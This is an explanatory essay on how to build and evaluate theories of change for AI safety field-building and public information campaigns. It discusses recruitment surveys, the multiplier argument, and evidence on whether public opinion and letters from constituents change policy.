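# Theories of change for AI safety field-building and public information projects, and how to evaluate them

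## AI safety field-building, public information projects and theories of change

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers study how to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend, how to notice when it does not, and how to keep it under human control. Governance work covers the laws, standards and company rules under which developers build and release such systems. Many people in the field worry most about a catastrophe that would kill a large share of humanity or permanently end human control over the future. People inside and outside the field disagree about how likely this is.

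People who worry about AI risk often think that too few people are working on it. Making AI systems more capable attracts far more money and talent than making them safe, so one more competent safety researcher or policy specialist might matter a good deal. This is the reasoning behind field-building, which aims to increase the number, skill or organisation of people in AI safety. Funders also call it capacity building. Many people who worry about AI risk also think the public needs to know more, because legislators seldom act on a problem that their voters have never heard of or have misunderstood. This is the reasoning behind public information projects, which explain AI risk to people outside the field.

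Both lines of reasoning can be challenged. More workers help only if they work on something useful, and a public that has heard of AI risk may still ask for the wrong laws. The outline of the blog series *A proposed approach for AI safety movement building* describes asking many people in the field about recruitment. Their vocabulary, opinions and priorities varied so much that its author found them hard to bring together, and was unsure whether to speed up recruitment at all, given concerns about its downsides.

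### The kinds of project

Field-building projects differ mainly in how much commitment they require from participants. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit in London, runs online courses in which small groups discuss set readings with a facilitator. Mentorship programmes require more commitment. MATS, for example, pairs aspiring researchers with established ones for a research project of about three months. University groups reach people earlier, while they are still choosing a career. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, introduces other students to AI safety through reading groups.

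Public information projects include AISafety.info, a reference website that answers common questions about AI risk, and Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated explainers. The best-known recent book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Campaigns also ask their audience to do something specific. For example, PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, asks supporters to protest and write to their representatives.

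One person can pass through several of these projects. A student might see a video, look up a question on a website, join a university group, take a course and enter a mentorship programme, and all five projects may then count the same new researcher among their results.

### What a theory of change is

A theory of change is a written account of the steps by which a project's activities, such as running a course or making a video, should lead to its intended result, along with the assumptions at each step.

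The American sociologist Carol Weiss made the idea popular in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995). According to her former student Sharon Rallis, Weiss helped create the field of programme evaluation. The text starts with a programme that trains disadvantaged young people for work. The programme rests on a large assumption, that these people are unemployed because they lack skills and work habits, not because the economy has too few jobs. It also rests on many small assumptions, which Weiss calls "micro-steps". News of the training has to reach the young people, who have to sign up, attend, learn something and then look for work. Employers have to hire them, and they have to stay in the job.

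Any of these steps can fail, and moderate losses at each add up. For example, if 90% of people got through each of ten steps, only about 35% would get through all ten. Weiss reports that job-training programmes at best raise employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent compared with non-participants.

Weiss wrote for the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation whose Roundtable on Community Change was trying to work out how to evaluate "comprehensive community initiatives". These programmes, many of them funded by private foundations, tried to reduce poverty in one neighbourhood by working on schools, health care, social services and redevelopment at the same time. Evaluators could track unemployment or school attendance, but they could not tell why these changed or stayed the same. Weiss read the programmes' documents and listed the assumptions she found in them. One was that about half a million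 dollars per community per year would make a significant difference, although the federal War on Poverty had spent far more at its height. She proposed that evaluators check such assumptions one by one to find out where they fail.

The idea predates the paper. The Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins* traces it to Donald Kirkpatrick's four-level model for evaluating training, from the late 1950s, and to the "logframe", a chart that links a project's inputs and activities to its outputs, outcomes and long-term goals. Weiss recalled in Harvard Family Research Project's *Where We've Been and Where We're Going* that she had urged evaluators in a 1972 textbook to work from a programme's assumptions, and that little happened for years. It is hard to establish who first used the phrase "theory of change". After 1995 it spread to foundations, governments and the United Nations.

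Vogel interviewed staff of 25 development organisations for a 2012 review commissioned by the UK's Department for International Development, and found no single definition of "theory of change" and no set method. There was agreement on a minimum, though: the context, the long-term change the project wants, the expected sequence of changes, the assumptions behind that sequence, and a diagram with a written summary. People tend to leave out the assumptions. The Center for Theory of Change complains that some documents called theories of change are essentially logframes, and an evaluator can test little in a chart of boxes and arrows if nobody has written down why one box should lead to the next. Vogel's interviewees also warned funders against making the exercise compulsory, because grantees would then fill it in to comply and stop thinking about it.

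### From inputs to impact: one short video

HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, sets out a simple theory of change as a chain from inputs to outputs, outcomes and impact. To illustrate the difference between these stages, suppose a small team makes a six-minute animation to correct the false belief that programmers write an AI system's behaviour line by line and therefore know what it will do. Developers in fact train the system on large amounts of data, and cannot fully predict or explain the behaviour that results. The figures for this video are illustrative.

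| Stage | Meaning | In the case of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The resources committed and the work done | $10,000 and six weeks of a writer's and an animator's time |
| Outputs | What the project produces | One six-minute video, online |
| Outcomes | Early and medium-term results | Some viewers drop the false belief; a few later take a course or write to a representative |
| Impact | Long-term results | A lower chance of an AI catastrophe |

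Reach, meaning how many people watch the video and for how long, comes between the output and the outcomes. If 100,000 people start the video and watch three minutes on average, the team knows that it has found an audience, but not yet whether anyone understood the video.

Other guides divide the stages differently. Government Communications' *Evaluation Cycle*, written for UK civil servants who run publicity campaigns, counts reach as an output and adds a stage called "outtakes" for what the audience thinks, feels or intends. It reserves "outcomes" for behaviour, which suits government campaigns that aim to change what people do, such as getting them to file their taxes on time. The wider definition of outcomes is more convenient for projects that aim first to inform, because it counts a corrected belief as an outcome and a letter to a representative as a later outcome.

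A label can also make a metric seem to measure more than it does. Government Communications lists the view-through rate, the share of impressions that end in a completed view, as a measure of outtakes. But a viewer can watch the whole example video and still hold the false belief, so for that video the rate should be treated as a measure of reach. The same guidance recommends that paid campaigns spend roughly 5 to 10% of their resources on evaluation. On a $10,000 budget that would be $500 to $1,000, perhaps enough for a small online survey that asks people what they now believe.

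### Counterfactual, attribution and persistence

Suppose the team runs that survey, and 40% of viewers reject the false belief after watching. To work out the video's effect, the team also needs to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the project. If 30% of the same people would have rejected the belief anyway, the video's effect is 10 percentage points. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the video, so evaluators look for a substitute, ideally a group of similar people randomly assigned to watch something else.

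Attribution means deciding how much of an observed change a project caused. It gets harder further along the causal chain. A viewer who enrols in a course six months after watching may also have read a book, followed the news and talked to a friend in the field. Weiss notes that an economic upturn or a new government programme can change a neighbourhood's figures while an initiative is running, so she thinks it is hard to justify crediting or blaming the initiative.

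National statistics are not much help either. With 100,000 viewers and an effect of 10 points, the video corrects the beliefs of 10,000 people, or about 0.004% of some 260 million American adults. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of around three points, which is far too large to detect that change. Weiss calls such population-wide indicators "sticky", meaning that they can stay the same while a programme does real good for the few people it reaches. So neither a flat poll nor a rising one would show whether the video worked.

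Weiss argued in Harvard Family Research Project's collection that evaluators who cannot assign people at random can still claim "a reasonable approximation of causal explanation" if a programme moves through its expected steps and participants respond at each step as the theory predicts. This argument is weaker than it sounds for AI safety projects, because the people who finish a video about AI risk, click through to a website and then apply for a course are disproportionately people who were already interested. They would take the same steps even if the video had no effect on them.

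The last of the three ideas is persistence, the share of an initial effect that remains after a stated time. Weiss cites a welfare-to-work programme in San Diego that policy circles hailed as a great success because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of the control group had jobs. Part of that difference had disappeared by a five-year follow-up. If the video's 10-point effect shrinks to 4 points after a month, its persistence at one month is 40 percent, and a survey on the day of viewing would have shown 2.5 times the effect that remained a month later.

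### Why the final result gives no feedback

A charity that hands out mosquito nets faces all of these problems, but it has the great advantage of being able to measure its results repeatedly. Malaria kills people every year in many places, so researchers can count the deaths, compare districts with and without nets, change the programme and compare again. Over time the charity and its funders find out which of their judgements were good.

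Projects that aim to prevent an AI catastrophe have no such count. Their intended result is that something does not happen, and there is only one world to observe. Suppose that a very successful programme lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9% (again an illustration). The probability of avoiding catastrophe is then 90.1% if the programme worked and 90.0% if it did nothing, so avoiding it hardly favours either hypothesis. A conventional randomised trial would need about 1.4 million worlds in each group to detect the difference. If the catastrophe does happen, it will be too late for anyone to use what it reveals. Smaller accidents with AI systems do occur, and they provide information about which dangers are real, but very little about whether a particular course or video made any difference.

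So evaluators have to work with intermediate outcomes, which are earlier changes that they can observe and that should be steps towards the final outcome. This is a legitimate approach. Weiss points out that evaluators of stop-smoking programmes count the people who quit and do not go on to study their health, because earlier research has already shown that quitting reduces illness and death. Similarly, once trials have established that nets save lives, a malaria charity can check that people sleep under them and need not count deaths in every village.

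In both cases, however, somebody had first shown that the intermediate outcome leads to the final one, which nobody has done for AI safety. An experiment can show whether the video corrects a belief. It is harder to find out whether corrected beliefs lead to enrolments or letters, but an evaluator can do it, and can occasionally find out whether letters influenced a vote. The claim that the resulting law or additional researcher makes a catastrophe less likely rests on argument. The argument may be good, but there are no data like those for cigarettes or nets to support it.

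Measuring the early steps is still worthwhile, mainly because it can reveal failure quickly. Weiss wrote in Harvard Family Research Project's collection that if residents do not come to the meetings that are supposed to mobilise them, evaluators can report the shortfall at once, without waiting for long-term data. Similarly, a video that does not improve its viewers' understanding cannot reduce risk by informing them. It might still reduce risk by another route, such as by leading a few already convinced viewers to a course. Weiss advises evaluators to follow several routes at once and to give one up only when the evidence shows that effects along it have stopped. Success at the early steps is less informative, since a video can improve understanding on every test and still not reduce the risk.

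Delayed results also make these projects hard to evaluate. Weiss notes that nobody knew how long community initiatives would take to show results, which made any reading of the indicators unreliable. Similarly, a student who takes an AI safety course this year may not do useful research for several years. Projects may also work towards whatever evaluators measure, which Weiss compares to teachers who "teach to the test". If a charity that distributes bed nets did this, continued malaria deaths would eventually reveal the problem. A video channel that maximised views, or even scores on a comprehension quiz, could go on for years without anyone finding out that it had stopped addressing AI risk.

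## The case for recruiting people into AI safety work

The usual case for field-building is known in the field as the multiplier argument. Someone could do a little AI safety work themselves, or use that time to get an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of the friend's life. The friend's career would contribute far more than the work the recruiter gave up, so a single success nearly doubles what the recruiter achieves over a lifetime. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, calls this version naive and defends a more careful one.

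Bergal works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work. Bergal's team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and its 11 staff make up a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity. The team has funded BlueDot Impact, MATS, 80,000 Hours and many university groups. So Bergal is arguing for her own team's work, though she also knows it better than most of its critics do.

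Bergal thinks the argument depends on two premises, one about how good the organiser's own direct work would have been and the other about how easily the organiser can convince equally talented people. Direct work means the research, policy and other work that reduces the risk itself. She spends most of the post on persuasion, where her team has data. On direct work she offers her intuitions and says she has no rigorous way to make the comparison.

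### How much recruiting has to achieve

Suppose an organiser gives up one month of direct work to try to recruit one person, who would then work on AI safety for 20 years. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Twenty years is 240 months. If the recruit is as productive as the organiser and would otherwise never have joined, the month breaks even when it raises the chance of that career by 1 in 240, or about 0.4 percentage points. The general rule is:

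*break-even chance = months spent recruiting ÷ (months of work gained × the recruit's productivity relative to the organiser's)*

One in 240 is a very low bar, which explains much of the argument's appeal, but the bar rises quickly under less favourable assumptions. It is also hard to check whether a project clears it, because a trial would need thousands of participants to detect such a small change.

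| Assumption | Gain, in months of the organiser's work | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 240 | 1 in 240 |
| The recruit is half as productive as the organiser | 120 | 1 in 120 |
| The recruit is a tenth as productive | 24 | 1 in 24 |
| Only the next three years matter, and the recruit spends the first of them training | 24 | 1 in 24 |
| The recruit would have joined anyway, six months later | 6 | 1 in 6 |
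| The recruit is half as productive and would have joined anyway, six months later | 3 | 1 in 3 |

The less talented the recruits are relative to the organiser, the more effect she needs to have on them to justify her time. If she is twice as good at direct work as they are, she needs twice the effect, and if she is ten times as good, she should probably stay in research. But averages can mislead, because 80,000 Hours argues that top performers are considerably more productive than their peers. If so, one exceptional graduate could make a programme worthwhile even if the typical graduate achieves little.

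The bar rises most, by a factor of 40, when the recruit would have joined anyway, which is a realistic case. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that meeting people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety sped her up by "like six months or something". Her colleague Julian Hazell said he probably would have found his way into AI governance "regardless", although a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster.

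If timelines are short, meaning that AI systems will overtake human experts within a few years, a recruit can contribute less, but the organiser's month of direct work keeps its full value because it happens now. A six-month head start also keeps its value, as long as all six months fall within the period that matters. People who expect short timelines should therefore focus less on finding newcomers and more on speeding up people who are already on their way into the field.

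Most programmes reach several people at once, which further lowers the required chance per person. If the organiser spends the month on a retreat for 30 students, even the assumptions in the last row require only about a 1-in-90 chance per student. 80,000 Hours uses similar reasoning to credit BlueDot Impact's seven staff with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That estimate depends on the assumption that the courses made each graduate now in the field about 10% more likely to join.

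The example also leaves out money. A recruit needs a salary for 20 years, and if donors have only a fixed sum for salaries, hiring one person means not hiring another. On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter on Bergal's post instead thinks that donors from the AI company Anthropic will soon bring in so much money that the field will run short of good people and projects to spend it on.

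### What Coefficient Giving asked people in the field

Bergal's main evidence about persuasion comes from two surveys, run by her team in 2020 and 2023, that asked people what had influenced their careers. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, or seemed fairly likely to do so. Some worked at AI companies, others worked at research, policy and field-building organisations, and others were early in their careers.

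In 2023 the team asked 329 people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current path. Some gave answers like "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, named by 25% of respondents, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%. Twelve percent named the conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

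These percentages are shares of people, and each person could list four influences, so they make each influence look larger than its share of the credit. The 329 people had 1,316 places to fill, and university groups took 82 of them, or about 6%. If everyone in the 60% had named only one funded programme, such programmes would have taken 15% of the places. The true share was probably higher, because some people will have named two or three.

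Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, published more detail about the 2020 survey. The 217 respondents listed 867 top factors, about 62% of which were not specific people, organisations, written works or discussion groups, but things like a supportive family or a naturally open mind. Still, 45 to 50% of all the factors were clearly connected to effective altruism or neighbouring ideas. Bergal writes that it would be surprising for so many people to name the same few groups and conferences if career choices were too random for anyone to influence on purpose.

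### Whether the programmes made the difference

The answers are much weaker evidence about how many people joined because of these programmes, since everyone surveyed had already entered the field or looked likely to. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, the opening post of the 2020 report, Eli Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories" and says they capture very little about people who left this path or never started on it.

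Suppose 2,000 students are equally interested in AI risk, and half of them attend universities with an AI safety group. Twenty students from each half eventually enter the field, so the groups made no difference to the number. A funder then asks those 40 people what influenced them. All 20 who had a group on campus remember it fondly and name it, and the funder reports that half the field credits university groups.

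The funder, Open Philanthropy, also chose whom to survey. In 2020 it invited 242 people whom its staff and advisers considered especially promising, and some of those advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Bergal says that her team found the 2023 respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, and that knowing who was running the survey may have reminded respondents of programmes it had funded. Her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the figures in her post are uncorrected.

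Prompting can have a large effect on survey results. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on measures that used answers prompted by a list of 34 organisations, works and groups, but 13th or 15th on measures that used only unprompted answers. The funder advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking, because the survey was not anonymous and some respondents may have been crediting it for projects it had paid for. The choice of respondents also matters. In *2022 80,000 Hours user survey results*, 61% of respondents called 80,000 Hours the most influential resource for their careers. In Coefficient Giving's survey a year later, only 20% of respondents put it among their top four influences of any kind. The surveys asked different questions, but they also asked different people, and a careers service's users are the most likely to praise it.

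Even an honest, unprompted answer does not show that the influence was decisive. Respondents to the 2020 questionnaire were told to brainstorm without worrying about whether something else would have had the same effect, which later questions covered. The published rankings count mentions and ratings. Of 50 respondents whose answers the funder checked in detail, about a fifth were also inconsistent, naming one organisation, work or group among their top factors overall but ranking a different one above it when choosing from the list.

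Bergal adds nine longer career stories from people she says she picked partly to illustrate her case. Some describe a decisive influence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, says it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed his research agenda and found his first colleagues. But someone had handed him a book about AI risk in his first week of university in 2015, and he had a grant for AI safety research before he reached MATS. The book, the grant and MATS may each have been necessary, so more than one project could count his career among its results.

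The surveys are also getting old. The 2023 answers mostly reflect what happened to people between 2020 and 2022, when many of today's programmes were new or did not exist. Only six of the 329 respondents named MATS, and Bergal warns against using the table to judge current programmes.

The evidence makes it hard to believe that field-building had no effect, since Hobbhahn's account and several of the others are specific. But the break-even calculation requires the change in probability for each person a programme reaches. Estimating that would require knowing how many people came to the groups and conferences and never joined the field, and how many similar people joined without attending. Neither survey collected that information.

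### Direct work or recruiting

Bergal thinks that many of the people whom larger organisations such as Apollo, METR and Anthropic's safety teams would hire next would achieve more by founding a field-building organisation or joining one early. She herself moved from technical grantmaking to capacity building because capacity building seemed several times more valuable, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the gap has narrowed, because opportunities in technical work have improved a good deal since 2021.

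*Now what*, a critical essay on LessWrong, compares the multiplier argument to a pyramid scheme, because if everyone followed it, nobody would do the research. Bergal's claim is only about the next few people, so this objection doesn't apply to it as long as recruiters are scarce. 80,000 Hours gives some evidence that they are. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, but only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. The policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for a round of its fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship. These numbers suggest a shortage, though 80,000 Hours is itself a field-building organisation that has received money from Bergal's team, and Bergal commented on a draft of its article.

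Bergal's own examples also give some support to the worry about endless recruiting. Of the nine people whose stories she tells, one runs MATS, one founded a conference about AI, and one hosts 80,000 Hours' videos. Their work may well be excellent, but its value depends on whether the people they reach go on to reduce the risk.

*Now what* also argues that many field-builders do not know enough about the work they are recruiting people for. Its author recalls graduates of BlueDot's course who believed a series of courses would make them researchers, and then got stuck. The author thinks a recruiter who has never had a research project fail cannot help such people much, and should spend six months doing research before trying.

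Researchers Bergal consulted take a position between hers and this one. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, agrees that the field does too little capacity building, but would like people who already do direct work to spend more of their time building capacity. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, does not know how many researchers could found a good field-building organisation, but thinks those who could should strongly consider it. He finds it very unclear whether MATS, which trains researchers, or Redwood, which employs them, has been the better way to produce safety research. 80,000 Hours also notes that direct work can bring people into the field, as when an academic trains students or an influential bill introduces many policymakers to the subject. A fair comparison has to count those effects as benefits of direct work.

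In a LessWrong exchange about short timelines, one commenter, who expects AI systems to outperform top human experts by 2028, guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. The commenter would already put less effort into reaching complete beginners. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation, and very little from research. The first commenter granted that their own objection applies much less to policy and communications.

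Bergal accepts that short timelines weaken the case for reaching high-school students. Most other people, she says, often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, so recruiting them still looks good. In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy found that two to four years often passed between a respondent's first contact with effective altruism or related ideas and the kind of involvement that would lead an adviser to recommend them. The two estimates cover different periods, so they could both be right. A funder with three-year timelines should use the longer estimate for a video aimed at people who have never heard of AI risk, and perhaps the shorter one for a fellowship.

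It is also unclear how many recruits the field can absorb. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire. Most of the applicants volunteered for interviews after reading an earlier article by the same team, so they may have had more trouble than most, but the people involved in hiring also described very large numbers of applications.

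A recruit who takes a job that another good applicant would have filled adds only the difference between the two of them. If the recruit is as productive as the organiser and the runner-up is 90% as productive, a 20-year career gains the field 24 months of work, and the break-even chance is 1 in 24. 80,000 Hours replies that the gap between the best and second-best candidates is often large. A crowded job market also helps Bergal's case in one respect, because an organiser who turns down a research job that hundreds of people want may give up very little. Recruiting is then most attractive for someone who is easy to replace as a researcher but hard to replace as an organiser, and for a programme that brings in skills that current applicants lack.

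Two other objections concern what recruits would otherwise do, and whether their work helps at all. One commenter asked why someone who has spent ten years feeding homeless people should move to AI safety, and described meeting dozens of people who felt pressure to switch regardless of their skills. In the multiplier argument, the recruit's alternative career usually counts for nothing, which is plainly wrong for a good public health worker. Another commenter suggested that efforts to interest people in AI risk contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if we count these companies among the effects of field-building, it has probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies should also count the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risk, without which the world would face the same dangers with less awareness of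 them. She also expects field-building to speed up AI development only slightly in future, if at all, because AI now attracts enormous resources from elsewhere. Her surveys cannot help to settle the historical question of whether field-building has done net harm.

### Programmes, events and content

Bergal thinks a course, retreat or conference can have a sizable effect without being exceptionally good, which makes running one a good bet for a wider range of people than producing written or video content. A few books, blogs and channels reach very large audiences, but most reach hardly anyone.

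Bergal attributes this to personal contact. At a retreat, a newcomer can talk to someone who does the work, ideally one to one, and even a mediocre schedule leaves time for that. She also speculates that meeting others at the same stage makes people take a career change seriously, after treating it as an abstract question online. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, credits his job partly to a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, personal contacts were the only factor that a majority of respondents said had affected, over the past year, their likelihood of staying in the effective altruism community.

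The contrast is probably too sharp, though, because programmes also have big winners. In the 2020 survey, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55% of all the impact that respondents attributed to effective altruism groups, while groups at some other leading universities received very little. This may reflect the students at those universities, or the age of the groups, more than how well anyone ran them. Either way, a new group elsewhere should not expect Oxford's results. Content also did fairly well in the same survey. Among the 34 listed influences, it received 20 to 30% of the reported impact, against 60 to 70% for organisations, though the funder did not adjust these shares for cost. But the list consisted of well-known items, so the shares don't reflect the results of blogs that few people read.

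For someone planning an information project, the main lesson is to distinguish the average result from the typical one. Suppose that 99 video channels get 10,000 views each and one gets 10 million. The average is about 110,000 views, and that one channel has 91% of the total. A funder who supports all 100 can be content with the average, but someone starting a single channel should expect 10,000 views. Similarly, the influence of Yudkowsky's writing is a poor guide to what a new blog will achieve.

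The multiplier argument is little help in deciding whether 10,000 views would be enough. On the most favourable assumptions, a video that takes six weeks to make breaks even if it raises the chance of a single 20-year career by 1 in 160, which is about 1 in 1.6 million for each of 10,000 viewers. Almost any video could meet that standard, and a survey could not show that a video had missed it.

A better test is whether a project gives viewers a next step. In Bergal's career stories, people often start with something they read and change their plans after they meet someone. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received a copy of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard, joined a weekly discussion in a dining hall and later went to a workshop and a bootcamp. Without the discussion group, the book might have had no effect on his career. Information projects that hope to recruit people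 can send readers to a course or a local group, or produce material that courses assign to their students. An explainer on a course's reading list already has an audience, so it can be useful even if, like most pieces, it never becomes famous. Bergal's team still wants more high-quality writing and video, especially work that might reach new audiences.

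## The case for informing the public and changing policy

Most people who watch a video about AI risk will never work in AI safety, so a project that reaches a large audience usually needs some reason besides recruitment. People who run such projects give four reasons. Some want wide public concern because they think politicians will not regulate AI strongly without it. Some think a much smaller number of constituents can influence legislators by writing to them. Others think people make better decisions about AI when they understand it, whatever the right policy turns out to be. Others would rather reach a few hundred officials and advisers than millions of voters.

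These reasons call for different projects. A briefing paper with 200 readers does nothing to make the wider public concerned, but it would be a great success if those readers were ministers' advisers.

### Wide public concern

The Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam foundation, has tried since 2021 to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing the public debate. Its director, Otto Barten, puts American awareness of existential risk from AI at around 15%, and calls low awareness a major reason why strong regulation fails. "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" he asks. He cites SB-1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. It isn't a very good example, because California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, and a year later signed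 a weaker law that mainly requires companies to disclose their precautions. Greater public awareness might have made the veto politically harder for Newsom, but most legislators evidently saw enough of a problem to vote for the bill.

According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, by contrast, most people already want AI development to slow down, and the obstacles include the race between companies and between countries. The organisation therefore focuses on turning public support into pressure. PauseAI UK expects large numbers of organised citizens to make useful legislation more likely, and PauseAI wants a movement in place before a sudden event creates an opportunity for political change. So far the numbers are small. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that PauseAI UK helped to organise and calls the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI.

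Barten and PauseAI can both be right because they are talking about different things. In its surveys, the Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list possible causes of human extinction and counts how many name AI unprompted. In the polls that find support for slowing AI down, pollsters ask about AI directly. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much voters care about an issue, as distinct from how they answer when a pollster raises it.

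Suppose a legislator has 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 favour a strict AI law and 30,000 oppose it. If 1% of supporters and 3% of opponents would switch their vote over the issue, backing the law gains 700 votes and loses 900, so the legislator does better by siding with the minority. If 2% of supporters would switch instead, backing the law gains 1,400 votes and still loses 900, even though support for the law in polls would still be 70%.

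### When public opinion changes policy

The key step here is from public concern to law, which political scientists have studied for decades. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each one within four years. They found that the wishes of middle-income people made almost no difference once they accounted for those of affluent people and organised interest groups. Even changes that 80% of the public favoured happened only about 43% of the time. However, middle-income and affluent Americans usually wanted the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes counted.

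In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, Paul Burstein (2003) reviewed about 30 studies and found that opinion affected policy in roughly three quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect, and that the effect was larger on salient issues. He later argued that such estimates are too high, because researchers mostly study issues that the public already cares about. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) estimated opinion in each US state on 39 policies. They found that state policy matched the majority view only about half the time, and that salience was among the factors that most affected whether it did.

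All three studies are observational, so they can't fully separate the effect of public opinion from the effect of events that influence both voters and politicians. But they agree enough to be useful. Majority support in a poll is weak evidence that a law will follow, and stronger evidence when voters care about the issue.

In an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 82% of US adults said the country should develop AI slowly and deliberately. But *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay whose author runs a think tank, describes the issue's salience as low but climbing fast. AI barely appears as a category in most general polls about voters' priorities.

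Voters may also start to care about AI without caring about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of different messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper recommends campaigning on everyday concerns because this will make AI more salient and create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce larger risks. It is a guess that the measures voters demand would reduce those risks. A parent who is angry about chatbots may want an age limit, which does nothing to keep a superhuman system under control.

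*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years in Seismic Foundation surveys across five countries, while campaigners talked about extinction more. A fall that large is a reason to check that the two surveys asked similar people the same question. If they did, it counts against the idea that repeating a message steadily builds concern.

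Sudden events may change public opinion and policy more than campaigns do. *Go Mobilize*, a study of protests against genetically modified crops, found that a few "trigger events" rapidly shifted public opinion and were crucial to Europe's move towards stricter regulation. Small protests against the crops had received a lot of media coverage, as AI protests do now. According to the study, AI protesters' main disadvantage is a lack of political allies. The finding about trigger events fits PauseAI's plan to build a movement before one happens, but the movement could wait a long time for an event it doesn't control.

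### Constituents who contact their representatives

If legislators respond to the voters who care, a campaign might not need a majority. Letters from a few thousand constituents could stand in for salience, because each shows that someone cares enough to write. ControlAI, a campaign group with fewer than 15 staff, uses this idea as one part of a larger plan. The first step, according to *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to draft policies that would prevent superintelligence, which ControlAI defines as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade each of them to take a position. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) counts more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people to British and American lawmakers, and ControlAI has since put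 the number of messages above 195,000.

Two field experiments suggest that hearing from constituents can change legislators' votes. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would receive phone calls from constituents who supported an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent half of the state's 70 representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished.

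These studies are much better designed than any available on national opinion, since chance decided which legislators heard from constituents. But they covered state legislators and fairly ordinary bills, and no wealthy industry was fighting the anti-bullying bill. The effect might be smaller on a national law that AI companies are spending heavily to stop. It might also shrink if legislators learn to recognise the form emails that thousands of people send through the same tool.

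ControlAI's success in Britain seems to have come mostly from meetings. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, reports that 125 British parliamentarians had signed its statement by May 2026, sixteen months after it began approaching them with no existing contacts. Among politicians it met who had not already supported the campaign, about half signed after a meeting. lgonza estimates that emails from constituents directly produced only about five to ten signatures. The emails may also have helped indirectly, since Leticia García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says they made the problem more salient to MPs. She adds that new supporters came more easily after the first 40 or 50, partly because politicians introduced their colleagues. She delivered the briefings for ControlAI, so she saw the process first-hand but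 also has an interest in presenting it favourably.

It is hard to judge how much a signature matters. The 125 signatures are a real achievement, because the statement mentions the risk of extinction, and staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing that word. But the statement's only request is that the UK keep its existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, so a politician can sign it and still vote against any particular bill.

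lgonza compares the campaign with eight others, of which Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is the most encouraging. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008, three and a half years after the launch. That campaign had 120 to 150 staff and more than 100 allied organisations, and most people already accepted that climate change was real. All eight comparison campaigns were well known and relatively successful, so they cannot show how often a hundred signatures lead nowhere. lgonza also belongs to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and discloses this.

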